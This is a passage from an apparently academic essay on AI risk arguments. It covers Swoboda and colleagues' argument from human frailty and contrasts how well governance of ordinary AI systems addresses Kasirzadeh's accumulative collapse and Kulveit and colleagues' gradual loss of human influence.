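Finally, people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Leading researchers such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues think this should reduce our confidence that anyone can judge the risk correctly, especially since people would probably have only one chance to respond to a superintelligent system that posed an existential risk. The last point depends on such a system being possible, which the argument from human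 frailty does not establish.

Governing ordinary systems well would help most against the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes, because working appeals and quick compensation would stop harms from piling up and leave institutions with more capacity for a crisis. These measures would do much less to prevent the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A benefits office could make accurate decisions, explain them and correct its mistakes promptly, while the people it served still lost their jobs to AI and stopped mattering to the government.
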